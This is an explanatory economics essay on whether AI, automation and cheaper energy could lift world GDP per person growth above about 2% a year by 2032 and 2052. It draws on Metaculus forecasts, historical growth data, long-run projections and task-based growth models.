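# Will AI, Automation and Cheaper Energy Speed Up World Growth per Person by 2032 and 2052?

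## The three scenarios and the arithmetic of growth

World GDP per person is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, divided by its population. It is the most widely used single measure of material living standards, and it has tripled since 1960 (Liu and McKibbin, 2025). Tripling over 65 years means growing about 1.7% a year. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI), other kinds of automation and cheaper energy will push the rate well above that, and how soon.

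In February 2023 Metaculus, a website that collects and scores its members' forecasts, published the report *Forecasting Our World in Data: The Next 100 Years*. Its forecasters described three paths for world growth: business as usual, stagnation, and a "light take-off".

### What the forecasters wrote

Metaculus asked forecasters to predict 30 statistics for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, all of them kept up to date by Our World in Data, an online publisher of long-run data. Any of the site's 2,000 or more members could enter the public tournament, and an average of 19 people answered each question. Metaculus separately recruited nearly 20 "Pro Forecasters" from the most accurate 2% of its members, and at least ten of them answered each question the group took up. Both groups forecast world growth per person. The reasoning in the report summarizes what the Pros wrote.

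The forecasters' most common prediction for 2032 was "business as usual". Some expected AI and the automation of labour to lift growth by then. Others thought stagnation was possible, with technological progress slowing and wars or pandemics doing further damage. For 2052 the forecasters saw "potential" for a "light take-off", which is weaker than expecting one. Some thought world GDP per person might reach about $60,000 that year, and Metaculus pointed out that this would require growth of 4.2% a year.

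The forecasters gave nearly the same causes of growth for both dates. They cited automation, lower energy costs, and better health and education for business as usual in 2032 and again for a take-off in 2052. The only substantial additions for 2052 were unspecified new technologies and possibly drugs or devices that improve human thinking. Automation and cheap energy already contributed to growth of about 2% in recent decades, so a take-off would require their contribution to become much larger.

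These views may deserve limited weight because the group was small and the growth question opened on October 19, 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the rules of *Forecasting Our World in Data*, Metaculus offered $16,000 in prizes for accuracy on the 2023 and 2025 questions but nothing for accuracy on 2032 or 2052, where only well-argued comments could earn money. Economic collapse counted as a possible answer to the growth question, whereas it would void nearly all the other questions. The growth forecasts therefore include some allowance for catastrophe, which lowers them slightly.

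### Dollars, prices and compound growth

Metaculus drew its growth chart in 2017 international dollars, and the $60,000 is almost certainly in the same unit. An international dollar buys in any country what one US dollar buys in the United States, and using 2017 prices for every year keeps inflation from being counted as growth. Correcting for purchasing power raises the world average considerably, because rent, food and haircuts are much cheaper in poor countries when their prices are converted at market exchange rates. StatisticsTimes' *Gross World Product per capita*, a compilation of official data, puts world GDP per person in 2025 at about $14,600 by market exchange rates and about $26,000 after the correction.

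A compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would take a quantity from its first value to its last. Growth of 4.2% a year for 30 years multiplies the starting level by 1.042^30, or 3.44. Dividing $60,000 by 3.44 gives the 2022 level that the forecasters' arithmetic implies, about $17,500. The three paths run as follows from that level.

| Path | Growth a year | 2032 | 2052 | Multiple of 2022 level by 2052 | Years to double |
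|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 1% | $19,300 | $23,600 | 1.3 | 70 |
| Business as usual | 2% | $21,300 | $31,700 | 1.8 | 35 |
| Light take-off | 4.2% | $26,400 | $60,100 | 3.4 | 17 |

Metaculus put no number on business as usual or on stagnation. For business as usual, 2% a year is a reasonable round figure, if slightly high. The World Bank series quoted by StatisticsTimes rises from $11,257 in 1990 to $21,405 in 2024, at 2021 prices, which is 1.9% a year. For stagnation, a sensible threshold is 1% a year or less, half the usual rate. Growth could easily fall in the wide gap between 2% and 4.2%. At 3% a year, world GDP per person would reach about $42,500 in 2052, a third above business as usual but far below the take-off figure.

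Small differences in a compound growth rate produce very large differences in the level of output, and it is easy to make mistakes when calculating them. In their comments on 2122, some forecasters calculated a rate "as high as 40%". According to Metaculus, this would multiply output per person by 78 thousand, but a rise of that size over a century corresponds to 12% a year. Growth of 40% a year would multiply output per person by about 400 trillion.

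### What the take-off would need from now on

Four of the thirty years have passed, and slow growth in the early years raises the rate needed in the rest. The latest World Bank level, $21,405 for 2024, is at 2021 prices, while the $60,000 target for 2052 is at 2017 prices. If growth ran at 2% a year between 2022 and 2024, the target is about $70,700 at 2021 prices, and reaching it from the 2024 level takes nearly 4.4% a year. Without converting the target, the required rate comes out at only 3.75%, which wrongly suggests that it has fallen.

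If growth stays at 2% for two more years, reaching $60,000 in 2052 will take 4.5% a year from the end of 2026. If business as usual lasts until 2032, the world will then need 5.3% a year for two decades, and if it lasts until 2040, 7.6% a year for twelve years. Anyone who expects $60,000 in 2052 therefore has to expect growth either to accelerate early or to rise well above 4.2% later.

### The medians, and what the question measures

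Metaculus plotted the Pros' median growth forecasts on a chart but gave no figures for them in the text. The public version of the question, *What will world real GDP growth per capita be* (RyanBeck, 2022), has stayed open, and other pages on the site show its forecasts. A panel beside *The Forecasting Our World In Data Tournament has launched!* (RyanBeck, 2022) gives a public forecast of 4.14% for 2032, from 73 forecasters. A panel beside *What will productivity be in the United States in the following years?* (RyanBeck, 2022) gives 4.48% for the same year, from 74 forecasters. Neither panel gives a figure for 2052.

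The 4.48% figure is probably an average that starts from the pandemic trough of 2020, so it may not put the light take-off twenty years ahead of the report's schedule. The report labels it a compound annual rate, which means an average since some base year. The same panel shows 3.47% for 2023 and 2.73% for 2025, and an average counted from 2020 would fall in much the same way. StatisticsTimes records a rebound of 5.53% in 2021, and ordinary growth of 2% or slightly more in the following years would bring the average down to between 3.2% and 3.4% by 2023 and to 3% or less by 2025.

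On that reading, an average of 4.48% up to 2032 requires growth of just over 6% in every year from 2027 to 2032. Each of those six years would have to beat the 2021 rebound, the best year StatisticsTimes lists. A base year of 2022 gives almost the same answer. A few forecasters may expect this, but it seems at least as likely that many of them answered as though the question were about growth in 2032 alone, for which 4.48% is a bold but far less extreme forecast. The public figure is therefore weak evidence about the level of income in 2032, and "business as usual" remains the better summary of what the Pros thought when they wrote.

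### Why 2032 is a weak test

A light take-off could be well under way in 2032 and barely show in the level of GDP per person. Suppose growth stays at 2% through 2029, then jumps to 4.2% and remains there. After three years of faster growth, GDP per person in 2032 is about $22,700, under 7% more than the $21,300 expected under business as usual. Growth over the decade averages 2.7%. By 2052, GDP per person reaches about $51,800, which is 63% above business as usual.

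One bad year could hide the take-off. World GDP per person fell 3.85% in 2020, according to StatisticsTimes. If it fell that much in 2032, after two years of 4.2% growth, growth for the decade would average 1.8%, which would look like slightly weak business as usual.

The early statistics may also be wrong. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) examines the American productivity boom of the 1990s. In February 1997 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by only 0.7% a year over the previous ten years, and its first estimate for 1996 was 0.8%. Statisticians later revised these figures, partly because they reclassified software. From 1992 to 1998 the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey of economists, kept its ten-year forecast for productivity growth at 1.5%, but growth over the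 following decade was between 2.1% and 2.7%. The forecast was understandable given the data economists had. Anyone who judges 2032 by the first figures published in 2033 will also be relying on data that may later be revised.

For 2032, then, the growth rate in the last few years of the decade is more informative than the level, but even that rate can't be judged without several years of revised data.

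### Where growth per person comes from

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. GDP per person is labour productivity multiplied by the hours that the average person works, counting children and the retired, who mostly work none. Productivity in turn rises when workers have more capital (machines, buildings, software) or when the economy gets more out of the same labour and capital. Economists call that last part total factor productivity, or TFP. They calculate it as a remainder, so it takes in new technology, better management and measurement error alike. Growth accounting puts all this in one line:

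growth in GDP per person ≈ growth in hours per person + α × growth in capital per hour + growth in TFP

The weight α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, commonly about a third. Statistical offices and research groups refine the formula. For example, the Conference Board's *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025) separates out the quality of labour (skills and education), which would otherwise be counted in TFP.

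The formula can be used to work out how fast TFP must grow in each scenario. If hours per person stay constant and capital per hour grows as fast as output per hour, as it tends to over long periods, capital accounts for a third of growth and TFP for the other two thirds. TFP would then have to grow by about 1.3% a year for business as usual, about 0.7% for stagnation, and 2.8% for a light take-off. An investment boom can raise growth for some years without any change in TFP, but each addition to the capital stock yields less than the last, so a boom alone is unlikely to sustain the light take-off's 4.2% growth for decades.

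People often forget that GDP per person also depends on hours worked. The Metaculus forecasters expected automation to shrink the American workforce by 2052, and many of them therefore expected productivity to rise faster than GDP per person. If hours per person fell by 1% a year, productivity would have to grow by about 5.2% a year to produce a light take-off. People might be very happy with the extra leisure, but GDP would not include it.

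Their forecasts for American productivity were much more modest than that. They expected growth of about 2.5% a year "for the foreseeable future", compared with 1.07% from 2015 to 2019 and 2.31% in the dot-com boom, and they described the gains for 2032 as evolutionary. Even if they are right, faster growth in the United States does not raise world growth by the same amount, because most people live in poorer countries whose growth depends heavily on adopting existing methods.

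The forecasters also worried that automation might make goods so cheap that the gains would partly vanish from GDP. Deflation alone would not cause this, because real GDP strips out price changes. If a product halves in price and people buy twice as much, real output rises. But statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, which can shrink as the product gets cheaper. A product that takes 10% of spending and grows by 20% a year adds two percentage points to growth. Once it has become so cheap that it takes only 1% of spending, the same 20% adds 0.2 points. Rapid progress in a few products can therefore add less to total growth over time, as slower sectors take up a larger share of spending.

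### Light take-off and explosive growth

Much of the debate about AI and growth concerns much faster growth than a light take-off. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current pace. On Metaculus, 166 forecasters answered *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, a question open to the public before 2025. They gave a 59% chance of at least one year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI arriving. This forecast is conditional on human-level AI being developed, and it covers total output, not output per person.

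Growth of 30% a year is the usual marker for explosive growth. At that rate output doubles in under three years, and with a steady population the world would go from $17,500 per person to $60,000 in less than five. A light take-off produces the same rise in thirty years, at 4.2% a year, so arguments against explosive growth often don't rule it out. A technology that raised annual world growth by one percentage point would fall far short of explosive growth, but it would provide almost half the increase from 2% to 4.2%.

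## The historical record: steady growth, slowdown and past technologies

American GDP per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year for the past 150 years. The United States is usually used to represent the frontier economies, the richest and most technically advanced countries, whose growth depends on new ideas rather than on catching up. The average held through two world wars, the Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers, which is the main reason to treat business as usual as the default. Liu and McKibbin repeat the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that the rate has been so stable because a new general-purpose technology arrived every few decades. Such technologies spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. If Jones is right, AI could be very important and still leave growth at 2%, because growth would have slowed without it.

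The steadiness is much clearer over a century than over thirty years. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, assembled data on 113 countries that hold 97% of the world's people. The table gives these countries' average growth per person, in per cent a year. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of mostly rich countries.

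| Period | United States | OECD | Other countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1931–1960 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1961–1990 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1991–2017 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

American growth has changed by up to a percentage point from one generation to the next, so a rise from 1.5% to 2.5% would not by itself show anything new. The world's average growth rate has changed less since 1930, partly because poorer countries sped up as rich ones slowed.

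### Has growth of 4% ever lasted?

Growth of 4% per person has lasted for decades in several large regions, all of which were catching up by adopting methods already used in richer countries. From 2000 to 2019, growth was 8.4% a year in China, about 7% in developing Asia and 4.7% in South Asia, according to the World Bank figures in Liu and McKibbin's survey. Western Europe grew about 3.8% a year in its long boom after the Second World War, and Japan grew about twice as fast. Growth in the United States averaged only 2.5% a year in its best thirty years in the table.

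The world's best long stretch of growth was from 1950 to 1973, when income per person rose by nearly 3% a year, according to Marques-Mendes's summary of the economic historian Angus Maddison's findings. Maddison's survey for the OECD, *The World Economy*, reports that total world output grew by an average of 3.9% a year from 1950 to 1998. World population grew by about 1.8% a year over the same period, so output per person grew by about 2.1% a year.

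The two decades after 2000 are probably the most instructive period. Regions with about half of the world's people grew by between 4.7% and 7% a year per person, but world GDP per person grew by only 2.24% a year, or 1.76% at market exchange rates. Rich countries, which produce about half of world output, grew by 1.5%, and population rose fastest in some of the poorest countries, which pulled the average down. A light take-off would need nearly double that world rate for thirty years, and China is no longer poor enough to grow by 8% a year.

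### Projections from past growth

Müller and colleagues built a statistical model to carry the record forward. They first smoothed out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, so that recessions and booms would not count as changes in trend. They then split each country's income per person, in logarithms, into two parts:

income of country i in year t = common trend in year t + gap between country i and the trend in year t

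The common trend follows the average of the rich countries, and its growth rate can drift slowly. Gaps tend to close slowly, with a median half-life of 233 years.

The model's median forecast for world growth per person over the fifty years after 2017 is 2.05% a year, with a two-in-three chance of a rate between 1.03% and 3.00%. The lower end is almost exactly the 1% threshold for stagnation, so the model implies about a one-in-six chance of stagnation. If the forecasts followed a bell curve, average growth of 4.2% or more would have a 1% to 2% chance. The model's figure is probably a little higher, since its extreme outcomes are somewhat more likely than under a bell curve.

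These odds rest partly on judgment. The width of the interval depends on how much the long-run growth rate can drift, and Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data contain very little information about that. When they assumed 50% more drift, the two-in-three interval for the next hundred years widened from 1.06–2.96% to 0.69–3.11%, still well below 4%. They also tested the model by withholding later data. Forecasts using data only up to 1977 were too optimistic for individual countries, and about half of them ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted range. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well.

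Kenny and Gehan (2023) used a different method in *Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050*, a paper for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. They estimated how a country's growth over ten years has varied with its initial income, age structure, schooling and temperature, and applied the result three times to project growth from 2020 to 2050. In their projection, world GDP per person rises from $16,176 in 2019 to $24,499 in 2050, at the same 2017 prices as the Metaculus target. That is growth of 1.35% a year, closer to stagnation than to business as usual.

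Kenny and Gehan's optimistic case assumes that every country beats the model's prediction in all three decades, by half of the model's typical error. World GDP per person then grows 2.85% a year and reaches $38,645 in 2050, compared with about $55,000 in a light take-off. They calculate that a single country has about a 3% chance of beating its forecast by that much three decades in a row. If the model's errors were independent across countries, the chance of every country doing so would be negligible. But a technology that reached every country at once would make those errors move together, so the 3% is a poor guide to what AI could do.

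The model is also fragile. It explains only about 13% of the variation in past growth, and Kenny and Gehan concede that they tried several versions and rejected some whose forecasts looked implausible. Allowing for permanent differences between countries raises the 2050 figure to $30,119, or 2.0% a year, and adding a time trend lowers it to $22,377, or 1.05%. Reasonable versions of the same model therefore give forecasts ranging from business as usual to near stagnation.

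Liu and McKibbin collected 16 projections of world growth per person, most running from 2025 to 2050. The projections average 1.87% a year and range from 1.04% to 2.88%. In the highest, by a team at Boston University, income per person in China grows by 6.1% a year until 2050. Most of the projections leave out AI, so while their agreement is good evidence about growth without a major new technology, it is very weak evidence about how one would change growth.

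### The case for a slowdown

The OECD's scenarios point to slower growth than the average projection. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025) projects that growth in the world's potential output per person will fall from about 2% a year today to 1.25% by 2050 and then stay roughly there. Potential output is what an economy can produce when it is neither in a slump nor overheating. If growth declined steadily, world GDP per person would reach about $28,500 in 2052, roughly 10% below business as usual but well above the stagnation path's $23,600.

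Guillemette builds the projection country by country. The main component is labour efficiency, which is close to productivity but leaves out the effect of having more capital. World labour efficiency grows by an average of 1.3% a year to 2050. Technical progress adds about 1 percentage point and catching up with the leading economies adds about 0.6, while climate damage subtracts about 0.1 and the lingering effect of recent weak productivity about 0.2. Growth slows because emerging economies get closer to the leaders and have less left to copy. China contributes 0.9 percentage points of the world's 2.9% growth in total output today and, in the scenario, nothing by the late 2050s.

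The projection depends heavily on the assumption that technical progress will run at 1% a year. Guillemette bases this rate on the record of the large advanced economies over roughly the past 30 years. OECD scenarios published before 2019 used 1.5%, and returning to that rate would lift growth in 2050 to about 1.75%, close to business as usual. Recent experience gives the 1% assumption some support. In *Resilient growth but with increasing fragilities* (2025), the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, puts potential growth per person in member countries at 1.4%, down from about 2.2% in the late 1990s. Still, anyone who expects AI to speed up technical progress will reject the assumption, and the scenario includes no independent argument for it.

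Ageing explains most of the slowdown in total output growth, because the working-age population will grow more slowly, but in Guillemette's figures the changing share of working-age people has almost no effect on world output per person. The scenarios count everyone from 15 to 74 as working-age, so some of the effect of ageing appears as lower employment instead. The effect is larger in some places. Sub-Saharan Africa gains 0.5 percentage points a year from its young population entering work, while South Korea loses 0.7.

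Liu and McKibbin tried to isolate the effect of ageing by running their model of the world economy twice, once with population size and age structure frozen at 2024 levels and once with the changes demographers project. A third run adds a boost from AI, rising to 0.6 percentage points in the United States by 2030. The figures are average annual growth per person from 2025 to 2050, in per cent.

| Region | Population frozen | Projected population | Projected population plus AI |
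|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| Western Europe | 1.63 | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Japan | 2.10 | 1.05 | 1.97 |
| China | 3.10 | 2.69 | 3.10 |
| India | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.86 |
| Africa | 1.33 | 1.47 | 1.78 |

Japan loses half of its growth to ageing, while Africa gains slightly. Liu and McKibbin assumed the same AI boost for every region, sized to return American productivity growth to its long-run 2%. In most regions this boost roughly cancels the loss from ageing or slightly exceeds it, which is the usual reply to worries about ageing. The last column therefore shows how large an AI boost would be enough to offset ageing, but it is not evidence that AI will provide one.

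Falling fertility could reduce growth more by limiting the number of researchers than by shrinking the workforce. New ideas are getting harder to find, so growth in the most advanced economies has relied on a rapidly rising number of researchers, and a shrinking population can't keep supplying more researchers. Open Philanthropy's study of explosive growth accepts this argument and treats stagnation as highly plausible by 2100 if AI does not take over much of the research.

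### Gordon and the great inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, makes the best-known case that growth at the frontier has slowed for good. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that a cluster of inventions between 1870 and 1970 changed life in ways that can happen only once. Electric light lit homes after dark, running water ended the need to carry water, cars replaced horses, and antibiotics prevented many early deaths. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and has not become faster since. Gordon argues that computers changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and office work.

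Gordon's evidence is total factor productivity (TFP), which grew in the United States by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.0% in the decade to 2004, then fell to 0.4% in the next decade. Gordon also expects an ageing population, stalled progress in education, inequality and public debt to hold growth back. Gordon therefore forecasts that US output per person will grow by 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040, which would count as stagnation if the whole world matched it.

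The main reply, which the economic historian Joel Mokyr has made, is that nobody can list inventions before they exist, and that better scientific instruments and computing make further discoveries more likely. American GDP per person also grew by between 1.5% and 2% a year from 2015 to 2024, about twice the rate Gordon predicted. But ten years is a short test, and part of the growth came from falling unemployment, which can't continue indefinitely.

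Gordon's figures also weaken the case for optimism. A light take-off would need TFP growth of about 2.8% a year, but the United States averaged only 1.9% in its best half-century, when electricity, the car and modern chemistry were spreading. World TFP can grow faster than this for a time because poorer countries are catching up, but a light take-off would still need faster growth than the United States had during the most productive wave of technology on record.

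### Wars, pandemics and climate damage

A disaster would have to do lasting damage on a huge scale to turn business as usual into stagnation. After thirty years, a world growing at 1% a year would be about 26% poorer than one growing at 2%. The 3.85% fall in 2020 would have lowered average growth over thirty years by only about 0.13 percentage points, even if the world had never recovered any of it.

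Growth averaged 1.9% a year from 1931 to 1960 in the data of Müller and colleagues, even though those years included most of the Depression and all of the Second World War. However, their data covered only 36 to 52 countries before 1950, and much of the growth was recovery after 1945. The figure is also little guide to the effects of a nuclear war or a pandemic far worse than Covid-19, but the world has usually recovered from the kinds of shock it has experienced.

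Climate damage builds up more slowly. Liu and McKibbin estimate that it will lower world output by 2.1% by 2050 on a middle path for emissions, and the other models they cite give losses between roughly zero and 1.9%. In Guillemette's main scenario, the loss grows from 1.75% of world output today to nearly 9% in 2100, which takes about 0.1 percentage points a year off growth. A much steeper estimate of damage, in *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation* (2025), raises the loss in 2100 to 36%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, that would take up to 0.6 points a year off growth, enough to push the OECD's 1.25% below the stagnation threshold. Guillemette's damage curves are smooth and leave out tipping points, so the worst losses could be larger. In all of these estimates, most of the harm comes after 2052.

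### Steam, electricity and computers

Earlier general-purpose technologies all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economic historians have estimated roughly how much each added to yearly labour productivity growth, counting both the new equipment and the efficiency gains that came with it. The figures for steam and electricity follow Nicholas Crafts's work, and those for computers come from David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

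| Technology | Starting point | Peak years | Lag to the peak | Addition at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | James Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | 80 years | 0.4 points a year |
| Electricity, United States | First public power stations, 1882 | 1919–1929 | 40 years | 1.0 points a year |
| Computers, United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1995–2004 | 25 years | 1.5 points a year |

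Steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830. Watt's engines burned so much coal that water wheels remained cheaper for many factories. Steam power spread widely only after high-pressure engines cut fuel costs and railways gave it a second large use. Its contribution fell to about 0.3 percentage points a year after 1870, once steam was already used in most of the places where it saved the most.

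The economist Paul David explained why the gains from electricity were delayed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Factory owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then put up light single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap a working one. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and they passed half only around 1920.

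TFP growth in American manufacturing then accelerated to more than 5% a year in the 1920s. David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. But the gain from rearranging a factory comes only once. After most plants had done so, electricity could keep adding to growth only through new uses, such as household appliances and air conditioning, which arrived more gradually.

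David was writing when computers posed a similar puzzle. American productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1995, although businesses were buying many computers. It then grew by about 3% a year until 2004, before falling back to 1.5%. Computers and related technology contributed about 0.8 percentage points a year before the surge, 1.5 during it and 0.6 afterwards. The surge came from very rapid falls in chip prices, heavy investment and the reorganization of industries such as retailing, where large chains used computers to manage their stock. It faded when investment dropped after the dot-com crash, price falls slowed (at least in the official data) and retailers had mostly finished reorganizing.

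The effect on world growth was smaller than these gains suggest, for two reasons. First, part of each contribution replaced an older source of growth that was fading. Computers added 1.5 points a year at their peak, but only about 0.7 points more than before. Second, the gains came in one country. The United States produced about 17% of world output in 2019 on Kenny and Gehan's figures, so an extra 0.7 points of American growth adds about 0.12 points to world growth until other countries make similar gains. A light take-off requires an extra 2.2 points of world growth a year for thirty years.

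The lags have shortened and the peaks have grown, which is more encouraging for optimists. If AI had the same lag as computers, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, its peak would begin around 2047, too late to produce $60,000 per person by 2052. If the lag halved again, the peak would begin around 2035. Three cases are far too few to establish a trend, and the starting dates are debatable. Counting computers from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s gives a lag of more than 40 years, about the same as electricity. AI also runs on existing computers and networks, which should save time, although firms may still need years to reorganize their work around it. Whichever of these starting dates is used, a peak before 2032 would mean a shorter lag for AI than for any of the three earlier technologies.

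### A technology that could replace labour in general

Steam, electricity and computers each took over particular kinds of work, such as lifting, turning and calculating. People moved to the work that remained, and output still depended on the number of workers and what they could do. If AI is another technology of this kind, the earlier peaks are a reasonable guide, and they suggest it would add perhaps one or two percentage points to growth in the leading country for about a decade. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, the number of workers would no longer limit output in the same way. Nothing like that has happened since 1900, so a model fitted to data from 1900 to 2017 can't be used to predict what would follow.

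The closest precedent for such a break is the Industrial Revolution. The OECD's summary of Maddison's work in *The World Economy* puts the rise in average world income per person between 1000 and 1820 at only about 50%, which is 0.05% a year. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) reports a tenfold rise from 1820 to 2010, which is about 1.2% a year. Open Philanthropy's study, which looks at total output over a longer period, finds that annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve fitted to the data since 10,000 BCE reaches infinite world output by 2047.

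That forecast is not credible. Growth in world output peaked in the 1960s and has slowed since, when the curve implies it should have kept accelerating. The early data are also very poor. Maddison's book of historical statistics, *The World Economy* (2003), notes that the most comprehensive evidence for the centuries before 1820 is on population, so the income figures involve a lot of guesswork. Even so, it is clear that growth once rose more than tenfold, which is a good reason not to treat 2% as fixed. It is much weaker support for a take-off by 2052, because even in Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, growth per person took more than half a century to climb to about 1% a year.

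## Growth theory: automating the production of goods and services

No country has had machines that could replace labour in general, so economists use growth theory to work out how such machines would affect growth. In most models growth rises, by an amount that depends on how much work machines take over, how quickly they do so, and how much the remaining human work limits total output.

### Why replacing labour could raise growth

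A bakery with ten workers may gain a lot from a second oven, but it gains almost nothing from a twentieth, because nobody is free to use it. Economies with a fixed number of workers have the same problem. A standard formula for it is

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is TFP and α is again capital's share of income, about a third. Doubling capital with the same workers raises output by 2^(1/3), or 26%. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last and again adds only 26%, while wear and tear grows in line with the capital stock. Eventually all of a country's saving goes into replacing old machines, and output per person keeps growing only if TFP does. In the long run,

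growth in output per person = growth in TFP ÷ (1 − α)

With TFP growth of 1.3% a year and a capital share of a third, output per person grows by 2% a year, the business-as-usual rate. If automation raised capital's share to 69%, the same TFP growth would eventually produce growth of 4.2%. A light take-off therefore doesn't require faster TFP growth. But growth would be only about 2.7% just after capital's share jumped, and would approach 4.2% over decades, as capital built up.

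If machines could do every task, α would be 1 and diminishing returns would disappear. Doubling the number of machines would double output, and part of that output could be more machines. As the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas point out in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), nothing in standard theory then keeps growth in single digits. The rate depends on saving and on how much a machine produces for its price:

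growth = share of output saved × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose a fully automated economy saves a quarter of its output, its capital is worth three years of output and 5% of the capital wears out each year. It then grows only 3.3% a year. Full automation gives explosive growth only if the machines that replace workers produce much more per dollar than today's average machine or building.

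### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

Economists who study partial automation usually divide production into tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used this approach to treat AI as the latest stage of a process at least 200 years old. The version in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) combines the tasks like this:

output = (sum over all tasks of a × y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

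Here y is how much of a task gets done and a is the task's importance. Firms use labour or capital for each task, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

At an elasticity of zero, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine, so extra wheels are useless. At an elasticity of one, each task keeps the same share of spending no matter how cheap it gets. Between zero and one, a task's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and tasks that stay slow or costly become bottlenecks.

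In this model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm replaces a worker as soon as the machine's cost falls to the worker's. The gain comes over the following years, as the machine improves much faster than a person would have. If AI follows this pattern, wide adoption could come well before a large effect on output. A sudden jump in what AI can do would be different, since it could make many tasks far cheaper at once.

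### A worked example

Suppose workers do every task, and tasks that take a share s of spending become free. Output rises for two reasons. Those tasks no longer hold anything back, and the people who did them can move to the tasks that remain. Together the two effects multiply output per worker by

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

If the elasticity is 0.5 and the share of spending is a quarter, the factor is 0.75^(−2), or 1.78. Each of the two effects contributes a factor of 1.33.

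This is close to what a light take-off requires. Growth of 4.2% a year from 2026 to 2052 would produce 1.74 times as much output per person as growth of 2%. Reaching $60,000 in 2052 requires slightly more, about 1.9 times business as usual, because growth has probably been near 2% since 2022. The table shows how the gain and the required share of spending depend on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output if a quarter of spending becomes free and workers stay idle | Output if those workers move | Share that must become free to reach $60,000 |
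|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 2.61 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 6% |

At an elasticity of zero, the only gain comes from having a third more workers on each remaining task. As the elasticity approaches one, the gain grows without limit, because people can use more of the free tasks in place of the scarce ones. Even if economists agreed about what AI can do, this number could therefore explain most of the disagreement between those who expect a small effect and those who expect explosive growth.

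The example generously assumes that the tasks become free. If their cost fell by 90% instead, the share needed at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 27% to 40%. But the example also leaves out capital. Higher output would pay for more machines and buildings, which would raise output further.

The gain is also a one-off. A factor of 1.78 adds about 2.2 percentage points a year to growth if spread over 26 years, or nearly 6 points if spread over ten. After that it adds nothing unless machines take over more tasks. The table shows shares of world spending, so automating a quarter of the American economy would count as a much smaller share.

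### Models that predict much faster growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) makes one of the simplest calculations. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, supposed that AI systems could do everything workers do and asked how fast an economy could build more of these systems. They used a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, machines with that capacity cost about $15,000. On these assumptions, an economy that saved 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year without any technological progress.

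The growth estimate is sensitive to the $15,000 cost of a machine worker. If that cost were ten times as high, the same formula would give growth of about 6% a year before depreciation, and perhaps almost none after it. The cost estimate also assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it includes computing and electricity but no robot body. However, hardware prices have fallen quickly for decades, and Erdil and Besiroglu conservatively held them constant. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that figure.

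Full automation may not be necessary for very fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from GATE, a model that links investment in AI to automation and output. In its default simulation, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI has automated roughly 50–70%. The worked example makes these figures more plausible. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 30% of spending free doubles output, and if that took four years, growth would be about 20% a year. The same amount of automation over 26 years would add less than three percentage points a year, so GATE's results depend heavily on how fast AI automates tasks.

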